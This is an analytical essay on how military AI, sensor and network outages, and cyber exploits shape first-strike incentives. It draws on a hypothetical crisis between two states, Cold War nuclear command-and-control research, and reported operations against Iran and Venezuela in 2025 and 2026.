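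Language models that recommend military action also make worse decisions when information is missing. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested several models on 136 scenarios, removing more and more of the information and scoring their decisions from 0 to 1. Scores fell slowly at first and then collapsed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started at 0.84 and initially lost very little. Contradictory reports did more harm than missing ones. One model still scored 0.74 with 40 per cent of the information missing, but did significantly worse when the same share was contradictory. The models tended to simplify the problem by relying on the most basic figures they had left, and to give flawed recommendations with confidence.

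Newer models may perform better, and tired human staff also make mistakes when half their reports are missing. But when the software's performance declines slowly and then collapses, a commander who watched it handle the first few losses well may have little reason to stop trusting it before the collapse.

War also changes the data that still arrive. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns that AI systems can perform extremely well on data like their training data but falter in new environments, and that false or poisoned data can easily fool them. A launcher under burnt netting beside a collapsed bridge may not resemble anything in the training set, even if Corvia has not faked any data.

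Human checks, the usual answer to these problems, can also fail. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reviews work on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions and disregard information that contradicts them, and reports that heavy workloads, time pressure and high stakes make it much worse. Staff also cannot verify a target against images they no longer receive. If there are only enough staff to check a shortlist, they cannot go back to searching thousands of images by hand.

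### What does a lost signal mean?

Corvia's president, at two in the morning, has one dead satellite and no explanation. Say she had put the chance of an attack that night at 5 per cent, and that an attack would knock out the satellite nine times in ten. What she should now believe depends on r, the share of nights without an attack on which the satellite fails anyway:

P(attack given outage) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × r).

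In peacetime r might be 2 per cent, but it might be 30 per cent if Tarn has been jamming for weeks without attacking. The difference is clearest over 1,000 such nights, 50 with an attack and 950 without.

| | r = 2% | r = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with an attack and an outage | 45 | 45 |
| Nights with an outage but no attack | 19 | 285 |
| Chance that an outage means an attack | 45/64 = 0.70 | 45/330 = 0.14 |

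With the scores used earlier, she strikes when the probability of an attack is above 0.625. When r is 2 per cent, every outage raises the probability above that threshold, so over the 1,000 nights she answers 45 real attacks and starts 19 wars by mistake. When r is 30 per cent, the same sensor and rule lead her to wait every time, so she starts no wars, but 45 attacks that the satellite did register catch her unprepared.

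The answer also depends heavily on r. If r is 3 per cent, the chance of an attack is 0.61, and she should wait. Probably no engineer could tell her whether her satellite fails without being attacked on 2 per cent of nights or on 3.

Her staff may also use the wrong rate. If Tarn began jamming last week and her staff still use the peacetime rate, they will tell her 0.70 when the right answer is 0.14. Tarn could exploit the opposite mistake. It could jam every night for a month, until Corvia's staff stop reacting to outages, and then attack on a night that looks like the others.

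Some innocent failures are so odd that nobody would have thought to count them. According to Lin, flares of burning natural gas temporarily blinded two American satellites in 1975. In the summer of 1980 a faulty component at the North American air defence headquarters generated false warnings of a Soviet missile attack. Carter considered that incident unimportant because the signals changed erratically and the international situation was calm, but he thought a less obvious fault at a tenser time could be more troublesome. The formula is consistent with this: if the president put the chance of attack at 20 per cent before the outage instead of 5, losing even the heavily jammed satellite would raise it to 43 per cent.

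A second satellite helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If both fail independently, the chance of attack rises from 0.14 to 0.32 in the jammed case and from 0.70 to 0.99 in the peacetime case. If one jammer covers both, the second outage adds no information. Carter wanted warning sensors that worked on different physical principles, which makes a shared failure less likely. Software can do this arithmetic instantly once someone supplies r.

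### Warning and interpretation

Even with a good estimate of the chance of an attack, the president would still have to work out what Tarn wants. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for a Singaporean school of international studies, distinguishes warning from interpretation. Warning means detecting unusual activity, and sensors and AI can make it much faster. Interpretation means judging the other side's intentions, weighing rival explanations, consulting allies and considering how one's own moves will look, and it is much harder to speed up. When China held exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, Taiwan reported the ships and aircraft, but governments could still interpret the exercises as a political signal, coercion or preparation for war.

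Phua worries that leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to explain what they have seen. Corvia might sensibly disperse its launchers after one satellite goes dead, even though the cause might be a faulty battery. Tarn would then see launchers leaving their bases, think an attack more likely and take precautions of its own. By dawn, both governments could be reacting mainly to each other's precautions.

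He suggests four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning: whether others can see the response, whether it is reversible, whether it creates commitments that are hard to unwind, and whether it narrows later options. Waking the staff and switching to a backup network would pass all four tests, whereas dispersing the launchers fails at least the first, because others can see it. Leaders can misjudge whether a response will be visible. During the Middle East war of 1973, American officials ordered a worldwide military alert as a secret signal to Moscow. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, remarked that they could not possibly have kept it from the public, and that thinking they could showed how little they knew about what they were ordering.

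The questions are a sensible checklist, but they do not remove the dilemma, because launchers kept in their garages to avoid alarming Tarn are easier for Tarn to destroy. Phua accepts that delay may be too risky in some crises.

### The reported nuclear alert of May 2025

Forgeries can make events harder to interpret even when the military's own sensors work. After India struck Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase on 10 May 2025, people on social media reportedly shared AI-made audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. This story has become common in writing about AI and nuclear risk. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) told it that July, and Nazir and Imtiaz later repeated it in rather similar words in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*.

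Neither article names the commander, quotes the recording or cites anyone who examined it. The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict* draws on interviews with Indian fact-checkers and describes many fakes from the fighting, but none is nuclear-alert audio. The clip may still have existed, because voice messages pass through private chats and disappear, and the fact-checkers say that cloned voices are harder to detect than fake video. But the report remains unverified, so it is a poor basis for claims about how close the two countries came to disaster.

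Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025) traced an altered video in which a Pakistani general, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appears to admit the loss of two aircraft. Several Indian media companies, including the large broadcaster NDTV, ran the story. Two other forgeries concerned nuclear matters. One was a memo supposedly confirming a radiation leak in northern Pakistan. Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* pointed out that the memo gave the time of the leak as "24-55 hours", misspelt "Confidential" and came from an agency of which there is no public record. The Pakistani fact-checkers at Soch Fact Check also judged it a forgery, and noted that on 13 May a journalist asked the US State Department whether it had sent a team to Pakistan after reports of radiation leaks. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* established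 that the second forgery used a clone of Trump's voice to warn of a nuclear conflict.

None of these accounts shows a government acting on a fake. Both governments could still telephone people, watch their own radars and hold press briefings. A leader who had lost those channels would have fewer ways to check a recording, and the recording might be about what he most needed to know. In May 2026 the Indian government debunked a video in which its defence secretary appeared to say that Pakistan had jammed India's systems a year earlier (News On AIR's *Govt debunks digitally altered video claiming Pakistan jammed India's systems last year* (2026)).

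### Acting on warning, waiting or delegating

Strategists of the 1980s worried that a side could keep most of its weapons but lose the ability to use them. They called an attack on leaders and command posts *decapitation*. Steinbruner estimated that 1 to 5 per cent of either superpower's nuclear arsenal could incapacitate the other's command system, and thought 1 per cent was probably enough. Lin summarises Ball as saying that 2 per cent of Soviet warheads could leave the United States unable to manage a coordinated and measured response. Blair put the number at a few dozen warheads. These estimates agree well, but they all come from outside analysts and former officers, and no war has tested them.

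If they are roughly right, counting the missiles that would survive an attack overstates a country's ability to retaliate. Blair (1985), in *Strategic Command and Control*, concluded that the weakness of the American command system ruled out effective retaliation and invited a Soviet first strike. In the strike-or-wait formula, such weakness lowers S, which stands for the result of being hit first.

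A government in this position could act on warning and send its orders while its communication links still worked. It would have to trust its sensors almost completely and decide very quickly. In Blair's timeline for a Russian missile attack on the United States, the missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive and the president has roughly seven minutes to deliberate.

The side that is struck first could instead wait and absorb the attack. It would then know for certain that the attack was real, but it might have nobody left to give an order and no link to carry it. Blair expected American missile submarines to survive for days, weeks or months, but their command network to collapse within minutes or at most hours.

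Or it could pre-delegate, giving subordinates authority in advance to act if they lost contact with their leaders. Blair reports that every American president from Eisenhower to Reagan did this with nuclear weapons or left existing instructions in force. Because an attack may disrupt communications, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* authorizes the head of the bomber and missile force to use nuclear weapons when there is clearly no time for the president to decide. It also requires commanders to ensure that they do not assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". A commander who loses contact therefore faces the same outage problem as the president, and may know even less.

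The instructions required a loss of contact and an attack, which Blair describes as confirmed nuclear strikes by an identified enemy. The attack requirement mattered because contact failed often. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific from Hawaii, regularly lost touch with Washington, and he passed his emergency authority down to officers who regularly lost touch with Hawaii. If loss of contact alone had been enough, two-star officers would have had authority to use nuclear weapons whenever the radio was bad.

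The documents obtained by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, suggest that presidents saw the danger. The presidents allowed almost automatic nuclear defence against incoming bombers, but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. According to Blair, President Bill Clinton quietly withdrew the delegated authority in about 1993. But sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, published while Clinton was still in office, said that parts of it remained.

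Steinbruner explains why no arrangement is safe in every respect. Armed forces need *negative control*, meaning nobody fires without authority, and *positive control*, meaning authorized orders get through and people obey them. In peacetime negative control takes priority. If a government maintains strict negative control in a crisis, an enemy can defeat the whole force by destroying its central command. So the forces shift towards positive control as a crisis worsens, partly through formal alerts and partly through thousands of local decisions that no leader directs. Pre-delegation reduces what an attacker gains by destroying the central command, but it makes an unwanted launch more likely.

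Conventional forces face a milder version of the same choice. If Tarn lets each battery commander fire when the network goes down, Corvia gains less by cutting it. But a commander who loses contact because of a broken cable might then start the war.

### Ending a war without communications

To stop fighting, a government has to know how the war is going and communicate with both its own units and the enemy. Carter pointed out that every terminal of the hot line, the teletype link between Washington and Moscow, was in a prime target area. He thought ordinary high-frequency radio could connect the two leaders after a nuclear exchange, once the upper atmosphere had recovered, but only if they had agreed beforehand to use it. He also asked who would be left to help end the war if the United States had killed the Soviet leadership, as some American military leaders had suggested it might.

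Carter illustrated the difficulty with a chain of eight steps. Soviet leaders order a limited attack, their forces carry it out as intended, American sensors measure it correctly, and so on until the Soviet order to stand down. He assumed that each step had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. The whole sequence then has a 0.9⁸, or 0.43, probability of working, so a limited war would probably not end as planned. The 10 per cent figure is arbitrary, and people might correct some errors along the way, but even at 5 per cent a step, the sequence fails about one time in three.

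Suppose that, in a war over the strait, both presidents agree to a ceasefire at noon, but Tarn's order reaches only four of its five missile batteries. The fifth fires at one o'clock. Corvia thinks Tarn has broken the ceasefire and has no quick way to learn that the order never reached the battery, possibly because Corvia itself had cut the link. An attacker therefore has some reason to leave the enemy's political communications alone even while it attacks the military ones, but the two may share cables and satellites.

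### Reasons to expect a pause

A blinded side may wait, although the argument so far has assumed that it panics. A commander who doesn't know where the enemy's launchers are has nothing useful to fire at, and units under strict negative control do nothing when they receive no message. Nazir and Imtiaz mention a proposal, called "default-to-delay", to design nuclear command systems so that unusual inputs slow them down instead of speeding up the alert. The calculation also favours waiting when outages are common, because a 0.14 chance of attack is far below Corvia's threshold.

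Whether a pause makes a crisis safer depends on how well Tarn's forces can survive it. If they can hide for a week and then retaliate, Tarn loses little by pausing. If they can't, a known habit of pausing gives Corvia more reason to attack, because Corvia can expect several hours in which Tarn won't fire back. Even a limited attack may not produce a pause. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* notes that an attack that slows a country's nuclear command may look like preparation for destroying its weapons, and so provoke the response it was meant to delay.

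An attacker also has trouble knowing what it has disabled. Imagine that Corvia strikes Tarn's network with an 80 per cent chance of success, and the network goes silent. A destroyed network is always silent, but an intact one might stay silent half the time to avoid detection. The chance that the strike worked is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. Corvia's planners still face a one-in-nine chance of a coordinated reply. They might accept that risk if Tarn's missiles were conventional, but probably not if they were nuclear.

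The Cold War estimates leave room for this doubt. Ball doubted that the American response could be controlled and gradual, but Lin noted that Ball did not expect a few explosions to bring down the whole American system, or American forces to miss an order to retaliate. Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* reports that, despite disagreements, the most credible assessment in the mid-1980s was that a Soviet first strike would still have met massive retaliation, though perhaps less coherent. That assessment contradicts Blair's 1985 conclusion, and no one has been able to test either view.

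A poorly coordinated nuclear reply may still do enough damage to deter an attack, but a poorly coordinated conventional reply deters much less, because scattered batteries firing at old positions may do little harm. Decapitation may therefore tempt an attacker more in a conventional war, where the second mover needs current information and coordinated fire to do serious damage.

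## Which AI capabilities can be lost in the first hours?

How much current information a force needs depends on how it has learned to fight. Jacquelyn Schneider sorted armed forces on this basis in CNAS's *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington:

- A *digitally independent* force uses almost no digital technology. It communicates by radio and fixed cable, and its weapons can aim only at what is in their line of sight. It coordinates badly over long distances but gives an enemy few useful cyber targets. Schneider named Cuba and Zimbabwe as states of this kind, and thought they had ended up there through lack of money or need.
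- A *digitally enabled* force fights better with networks but can manage without them. Its radar stations might take targets from elsewhere and still find their own when the line goes dead. Most states belong here, from Japan and South Korea to Iran and Brazil.
- A *digitally dependent* force plans its campaigns around networks and has not kept up the means to fight without them. Few states, if any, had gone that far by 2016, but Schneider saw the United States, Britain and increasingly China moving that way.

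A force that moves from independence towards dependence becomes stronger and easier to cripple at the same time. This is Schneider's capability/vulnerability paradox.

She explains it with the SA-3, an old Soviet anti-aircraft missile system. Its analogue radar display is hard to read, so crews need a lot of training, and headquarters can pass them only a few targets. A digital upgrade, the Pechora 2M, tracks more targets at a greater range, and its advertised chance of destroying one is between 0.72 and 0.99, compared with 0.5 for the original. But an enemy can get into the upgraded system through the network that connects the radar to headquarters, the software, or computer parts from outside suppliers. Crews who have only used the digital display may also fail to notice when it shows them something false.

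Suppose the upgraded radar destroys its target 85 per cent of the time, and compare three crews.

| Crew | Chance of a kill, network up | Chance of a kill, network down | What an attacker gains by cutting the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: old radar | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Enabled: new radar, can still aim by hand | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Dependent: new radar, cannot aim by hand | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

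The dependent crew still does better on average than the crew with the old radar if the network is up more than 59 per cent of the time (0.5/0.85). A defence ministry can therefore be right to buy the upgrade even though it gives a neighbour a reason to attack first. The enabled crew gets most of the upgrade's benefit, though in practice it would probably score slightly below 0.85 because it must spend some of its training time on aiming by hand. It also offers the attacker less than half the reward that the dependent crew does.

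Schneider also gives a real case, though it is less certain than her example. In 2007, Israeli aircraft entered Syrian airspace and Syria's fairly competent air defences did not react. Later reports suggested that Israel may have shut them down with a cyberattack just beforehand.

### Why both sides are tempted

The weaker side in a crisis may think it can survive only by crippling the stronger side's networks, so it is tempted to attack them first. The stronger side knows this, and knows how badly it would fight without them. Schneider argues that the stronger side is therefore tempted to use its superiority early, to destroy whatever the weaker side would attack with. In the strike-or-wait formula, the stronger side's dependence on its networks raises F, the result of striking first, for the weaker side and lowers S, the result of being struck first, for the stronger side. Each change lowers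 that side's threshold for striking first.

The case is easier to accept for the weaker side than for the stronger. A first strike protects the stronger side's networks only if it can find and destroy the threat to them. It might destroy missile batteries or large jammers, but it can't bomb malicious software already inside the stronger side's own computers. Against that software, the stronger side would gain from striking first only by using its networks while they still work, which is the argument Corvia's generals made at two in the morning. A much stronger force may also expect to win without its networks, though slowly, and so have less reason to hurry.

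Schneider also relied on what she described as a consensus that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. Her chart of capability against vulnerability marked high capability with low vulnerability as impossible with the technology of the time. If defenders could make their networks much harder to enter, that combination would become possible and the paradox would weaken.

Her historical comparison is with oil. The internal combustion engine made armies and navies far more effective, but also dependent on fuel. In 1941 an American embargo threatened to immobilize the Japanese navy, and this weighed heavily in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. Schneider calls the attack pre-emptive, but it fits the definition of a preventive attack better, because Japan feared running short of oil more than it feared an imminent American strike. Fuel stocks also run down over months, whereas a satellite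 link can fail in seconds. The comparison works best for things that outsiders supply, such as advanced chips or access to a foreign company's satellites, because the supplier can cut them off without using force.

Schneider developed the argument in her doctoral dissertation, *The Information Revolution and International Stability* (2018), and later set out two conditions for the danger. A state must depend heavily on the new capability, and its adversaries must be able to exploit the weaknesses that come with it. A force is therefore safe if nobody can reach its network or if it barely needs the network. She thought that more centralization and dependence on data would increase instability. Military AI can bring both, since it tends to concentrate computing in a few large sites and needs a constant supply of new data.

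### Does AI add anything new?

Kunertova (2026) concludes that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability. She argues that the risks are familiar from cybersecurity but that their consequences grow as forces come to rely on the software. Complex AI systems also break down on their own, which makes it harder to tell an attack from an accident. Her study for the Atlantic Council and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, draws on published sources, expert interviews and a closed workshop in Washington.

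This agrees with the radar example, in which the crew could already lose its network and be misled by its own display. AI seems mainly to move a force from enabled towards dependent. That is still a large change, because in the illustration it more than doubles the reward for cutting the network.

Kunertova divides military AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and considers attacks on each:

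- An enemy can corrupt the data used for training, blind the sensors that supply new data, or feed them false signals.
- An enemy can steal a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, or flood the model with material that fits no pattern it knows.
- An enemy can cut a data centre's electricity or cooling, damage the cables that serve it, or tamper with its chips before delivery.

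The experts thought four attacks most likely: blinding the sensors on surveillance platforms, spreading misinformation to confuse the algorithms, damaging undersea cables, and spying in suppliers' laboratories. An attacker could blind sensors and cut cables on the first night of a war. Spying and corrupting training data have to start long before the war, so neither gives a leader much reason to hurry once a crisis has begun.

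They also considered people the most vulnerable part of the system, because attackers can deceive them and they lose skills they no longer practise. They ranked data and algorithms next and computing power last. Ranking computing power last may be right for an alliance with computers in many countries, but it may be wrong for a headquarters whose targeting depends on one server room. The ranking rests on expert opinion, and Kunertova reports no tests that support it.

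### What an attacker can take away

Some of these capabilities disappear quickly, while others can survive almost anything. The table shows how they differ.

| Capability | Can an enemy destroy it? | Can an enemy block it? | Can its owner copy it? | Can its owner move it within an hour? | Does disclosure spoil it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor feeds | Yes, by hitting the sensors | Yes, by jamming or dazzling | Old images only | Aircraft and vehicles, yes | Partly: the enemy can hide or use decoys |
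| Data links | Yes | Yes | Only by having spare routes | Terminals yes, cables no | Partly: the enemy learns what to jam |
| Computing sites | Yes | Yes, by cutting power, cooling or cables | No, but another site can take over the work | No | Only by making them easier to target |
| Trained models | Only by destroying every copy | Only by cutting off data or computing | Yes | Yes, over a fast link | Partly: the enemy learns what fools them |
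| Drones | Yes | Partly, if they need links | No, only the software | Yes | Partly: the enemy adapts |
| Cyber exploits | Yes, by fixing the flaw | Yes, by disconnecting the target | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Sensor data loses value quickly, even without an attack. Tarn's trucks move every few hours, so a picture from midnight is nearly useless by dawn. Corvia can back up the picture, but the copies won't show where the trucks are now.

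Data links are easy to interrupt but often easy to restore. Kunertova notes that the effects of electronic warfare can be reversible, but that it is limited by range and power and requires detailed knowledge of the enemy's signals. Jamming a link may therefore reveal how much the attacker knows about it and give the other side a reason to change it.

Computing sites are harder to interrupt but take far longer to replace. The US Air Force's Distributed Common Ground System, a network of centres that process intelligence from aircraft and other sources, had 12 operational sites when Schneider wrote about it. If aircraft could not send their data to these centres, they would have to land and upload it through systems not built for the purpose. The aircraft and their cameras would still work, but commanders would get the results late.

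A trained model is a file, so an owner who keeps copies in ten places does not lose it when an enemy destroys one of them. Corvia has to distribute its copies before the crisis, because copying takes time and the links that carry the copies may be the first things to fail. A 10-gigabit fibre connection can carry a 100-gigabyte file in 80 seconds, while a satellite terminal sending 20 megabits a second would need about 11 hours. Each copy also needs a computer to run on and recent data. After a successful strike on its sensors, Corvia might still have an intact model but only yesterday's photographs for it to analyse.

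Theft, unlike destruction, leaves the owner with a working model. The thief can study the stolen copy at leisure and find out which patterns of paint or netting make it overlook a launcher. That knowledge can also lose its value, since the patterns may stop working once Corvia sees them and retrains the model. Tarn therefore has some reason to save them for when they matter most.

The more a drone can do by itself, the less it is affected by losing its link. Kunertova says jamming works against autonomous drones only if they communicate with each other to adjust their actions. Without a link, a drone with onboard computing can keep flying and may still recognize a target, but nobody can redirect it.

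The software that supports a weapon can also be a weak point. The US Navy once had its own hackers attack the system that tracked the health and maintenance of its F-35 fighters, and they got in undetected. Schneider warned that without manual records, an attack on that system could ground a fleet. A malfunction can have a similar effect without an attack, as when a faulty router grounded 1,200 United Airlines flights in one day in July 2015.

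### Ukraine's computers abroad

Ukraine has protected its data from missiles by moving it out of the country. In an Atlantic Council opinion essay, *The coming compute war in Ukraine*, Kaluderovic (2026) reports that more than ten petabytes (ten million gigabytes) of data from ministries, universities, companies and individuals had gone to cloud services by mid-2022. A strike on a server in Kyiv could no longer erase essential records, but Ukraine now needed working connections to reach them. Any military software that ran on the same kind of service also needed working connections.

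The connections carry less data than AI could use. One high-definition video feed from a drone takes about 10 megabits a second, and a terminal for Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces rely on, can send 10 to 30. Each terminal can carry one to three feeds and little else. Kaluderovic points out that no commander would send video from 800 drones at once, which would take at least 267 terminals, but even a handful of feeds, along with the data needed to coordinate the other drones, can create a bottleneck.

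She calls Starlink a single point of failure. The satellites are hard to jam, but Russian forces can jam the terminals on the ground, hackers can attack the network, and the company can change its policy. Reuters reported in July 2025 that a global Starlink outage had affected Ukrainian military communications. Kaluderovic predicts that Ukraine's current way of fighting would collapse within days if it lost the service. Even if she is right, days are much longer than the minutes or hours in which a first strike is supposed to give an advantage, so a commander would have some time to fire at known targets and find other ways to pass orders.

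To show what losing the cloud would mean, she imagines a battle near Kharkiv in which Russian jammers cut off 800 Ukrainian drones 18 minutes into their mission. The drones keep flying, but they follow old instructions while the Russian guns move away. The scenario is plausible but invented, and the essay argues for spending more on military computing.

Attacks on electricity affect computing more slowly. Russia began its campaign against Ukraine's power grid in October 2022 and has destroyed about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half the pre-war level. The loss of power reduces domestic computing and makes Ukraine more dependent on foreign services and the links to them. Such a campaign can wear a country down, but it gives neither side much reason to attack immediately rather than a week later.

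Russia relies more on computers on its own territory, connected by fibre-optic cable. This makes its computing harder to jam, but Russia has to defend the buildings that house it. Kaluderovic counts about 251 data centres in Russia and 58 in Ukraine. These counts are a weak measure of military strength, because one large centre may do more work than dozens of small ones, and they don't show how many centres serve the armed forces.

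Some newer Ukrainian interceptor drones lock onto a Russian drone with a small camera and processor that cost less than a smartphone, then switch off their radio link, leaving no signal to jam. An enemy gains nothing by cutting a link the drone no longer uses, so a weapon like this adds little to the reward for striking first.

### Exploits that expire

An exploit is a way of using a software flaw to get into someone else's system. It can become worthless without any attack, because a routine update may fix the flaw at any time. It may also stop working once used, since a victim who works out what happened will usually fix the flaw.

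In peacetime this favours restraint, because a state that wastes an exploit on a minor quarrel will not have it for a major one. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that the incentive reverses in an acute crisis. Once war looks likely, a state that saves its exploit may lose it when the other side tightens its defences. They compare the situation with Japan's in December 1941. A navy that has secret torpedoes that work in shallow harbours, and sees war as inevitable, will want to use them before the enemy finds a defence.

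Healey and Jervis accept that cyberattacks have generally had a calming effect so far. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Donald Trump called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people and allowed an attack on Iranian computer systems instead. Iran did not respond with violence. Healey and Jervis call this pressure release, and they expect it to continue while relations between states are fairly calm. But they worry that nearly all the reassuring evidence comes from the years since 1991, when the major powers had other reasons to avoid fighting each other.

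A crisis can reverse the incentive to wait. Suppose Corvia has an exploit that would disable Tarn's targeting network, and that in normal times Tarn has a 1 per cent chance each day of blocking it. After a month the exploit has a 0.99³⁰, or 0.74, chance of still working, so Corvia can wait. Then the patrol boats collide, and Tarn's engineers start changing passwords, installing updates and disconnecting machines. If this gives them a 20 per cent chance each hour of blocking the exploit, it has only a 0.8¹², or 0.07, chance of still working after 12 hours.

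Corvia must still judge how likely war is. Suppose the exploit is worth 20 points in a war, and Corvia would lose about 18.6 of them by waiting 12 hours if war broke out. If there would otherwise have been peace, using the exploit might start a war and lose Corvia 25 points, the difference between P and F. Corvia should then use it only if the chance of war is above 25/(25 + 18.6), or 0.57. If its president thinks Tarn would tolerate a cyberattack that kills nobody, so that Corvia would lose only 5 points by using the exploit needlessly, her threshold drops to 5/(5 + 18.6), or 0.21.

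In surveys by Sarah Kreps and Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate against a cyberattack than against a physical attack that did the same damage. Healey and Jervis worry that the belief that cyberattacks are mild may encourage an enemy to try a surprise attack. If Corvia's president expects to lose 5 points and Tarn responds as though she had fired missiles, she will have started a war that, by her own calculation, she should have avoided.

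Jim Miller, formerly the Pentagon's third-ranking official, has said that the incentives to begin a conflict with a significant attack in cyberspace and outer space are "enormous". A report he co-wrote on crises between the United States and Russia describes the same fear that the chance to act will soon pass.

There are good reasons to doubt that the pressure would be so strong. Healey and Jervis cite Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who argue that exploits may not be ready when a sudden crisis comes and often have limited or uncertain effects. The historian Lawrence Freedman asks what the attacker does after the first blow, since hackers can't occupy territory and the victim may respond with ordinary weapons while it repairs its systems. For a cyberattack to be worth the risk, Corvia would probably have to follow it with missiles while Tarn's network was down. The rest of Corvia's force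 would need to be ready to act in that time, which might be only an hour.

AI could increase or reduce the pressure on Corvia to use its exploit. If AI helps Tarn's engineers find flaws faster, the exploit will stop working sooner, so Corvia has more reason to use it early. But losing an exploit matters less if AI also helps Corvia find replacements.

### Which attacks seem mild?

Kunertova's workshop gives some idea of what officials might try first. Participants considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by many AI-enabled drones, and ranked the possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. Diplomacy and electronic warfare tended to come first, often together. Conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and high-power microwaves, came next. Participants saw economic sanctions as a medium-term tool. They considered a nuclear explosion designed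 to burn out electronics the least likely and most escalatory response, and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

They thought that how escalatory an attack was depended on its target, the physical damage and whether anyone died, and that using AI did not in itself make it more escalatory. But they accepted that AI's speed, autonomy and opacity could make escalation by mistake more likely.

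The exercise concerned a response to an attack that had already happened, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone would strike first. Participants placed cyberattacks alongside conventional strikes, so it also doesn't show that officials consider cyberattacks harmless. They chose electronic warfare early, which could be a problem in a crisis where no one has fired yet, because the officials ordering jamming would see it as a moderate step, but Corvia's president might take it for the start of an attack.

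### Attacks on a rival's AI programme

A state might also attack data centres to stop a rival from developing more powerful AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state which made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if that failed, by bombing its data centres. Such an attack would be preventive, because it would be meant to stop a future shift in power.

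Suppose Tarn is training a model that Corvia expects will give Tarn a decisive advantage in two years. Corvia might attack the training site even with no troops on alert and no fear of a strike that night, because it wants to prevent the model from existing. That attack would gain Corvia little in the present fight over the strait. An attack on a targeting centre would affect that fight because Tarn is using the centre now, but most of the attack's value to Corvia may be gone in a few hours.

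Copies also limit what an attack on a training site can achieve. If Tarn has already stored a copy of the finished model elsewhere, destroying the training site delays the next model but leaves Tarn with the current one.

Tarn may train new models and analyse satellite images for its army on different machines in the same building. If Corvia bombs the building to slow Tarn's research, Tarn's generals also immediately lose part of their targeting system, and they have to decide whether more missiles are on the way.

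## What did the first strikes of 2025 and 2026 achieve?

Three recent campaigns began with attacks on radars, radios or networks. Israel and then the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in January 2026, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. These campaigns can help show whether an attacker can disable enough in the first hours to matter, and whether the side that is hit then fights badly. Most of what is known about the opening attacks comes from the attackers, who had reasons to praise their work and to hide how they did it. It is easier to check what the other side did afterwards.

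### Iran, June 2025

Israel opened the war on 13 June 2025. Its aircraft, along with drones that its agents had smuggled into Iran, hit air defences and missile launchers and killed several of Iran's most senior commanders on the first morning. Despite these losses, Iran fired its first large salvo of ballistic missiles at Israel that evening and was still firing shortly before the ceasefire on 24 June.

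The United States joined in on 22 June by attacking the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Esfahan. According to DefenseScoop (2025), seven B-2 stealth bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs and a submarine fired Tomahawk cruise missiles. The operation involved 125 aircraft, and some of the fighters acted as decoys to draw Iran's air defences away from the bombers.

Hackers also helped, according to unnamed US officials in The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026). Breaking into a military system inside one of the fortified sites would have been difficult, so the hackers attacked an "aim point", a mapped network node such as a router or server, on a separate military system connected to the sites. The officials said this helped stop Iran from launching surface-to-air missiles at the American aircraft. The strikes on all three sites took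 under half an hour, so the hack did not have to last long.

Space Force generals said their service had also helped, by using "spectrum warfare" (operations against or through radio signals) to get the bombers in and out unchallenged and by providing GPS support for the bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported their remarks that September.

It is hard to say how much the hacking mattered. By then Israel had been bombing Iran's air defences for nine days, the B-2 is hard for radar to detect, and the decoys were flying elsewhere. Any of these could explain why the missile batteries did not fire. The officials would not say what device the hackers had attacked, and The Record withheld some details at their request.

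Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar the next day, and the fighting ended the day after that, but the dispute continued. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the attack had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, but that Tehran had since been stalling to restock its missiles and restart its nuclear ambitions. Even on his account, a nearly perfect first strike delayed the next war by only eight months.

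### Caracas, January 2026

The raid on Caracas is the clearest success of the three. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and others "began layering different effects" as commandos approached in helicopters, to "create a pathway" for them. Officials told The Record that cyber operations had cut the capital's power and disrupted air defence radar and handheld radios. Such disruption may keep defenders from seeing the helicopters, or from warning others if they do.

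President Donald Trump claimed credit for the blackout, attributing it to "a certain expertise that we have", according to CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* The Space Force later showed the Wall Street Journal satellite jammers that its personnel said had supported operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force shows WSJ jammers used in Venezuela, Iran ops*, a third-hand summary of the Journal's report.

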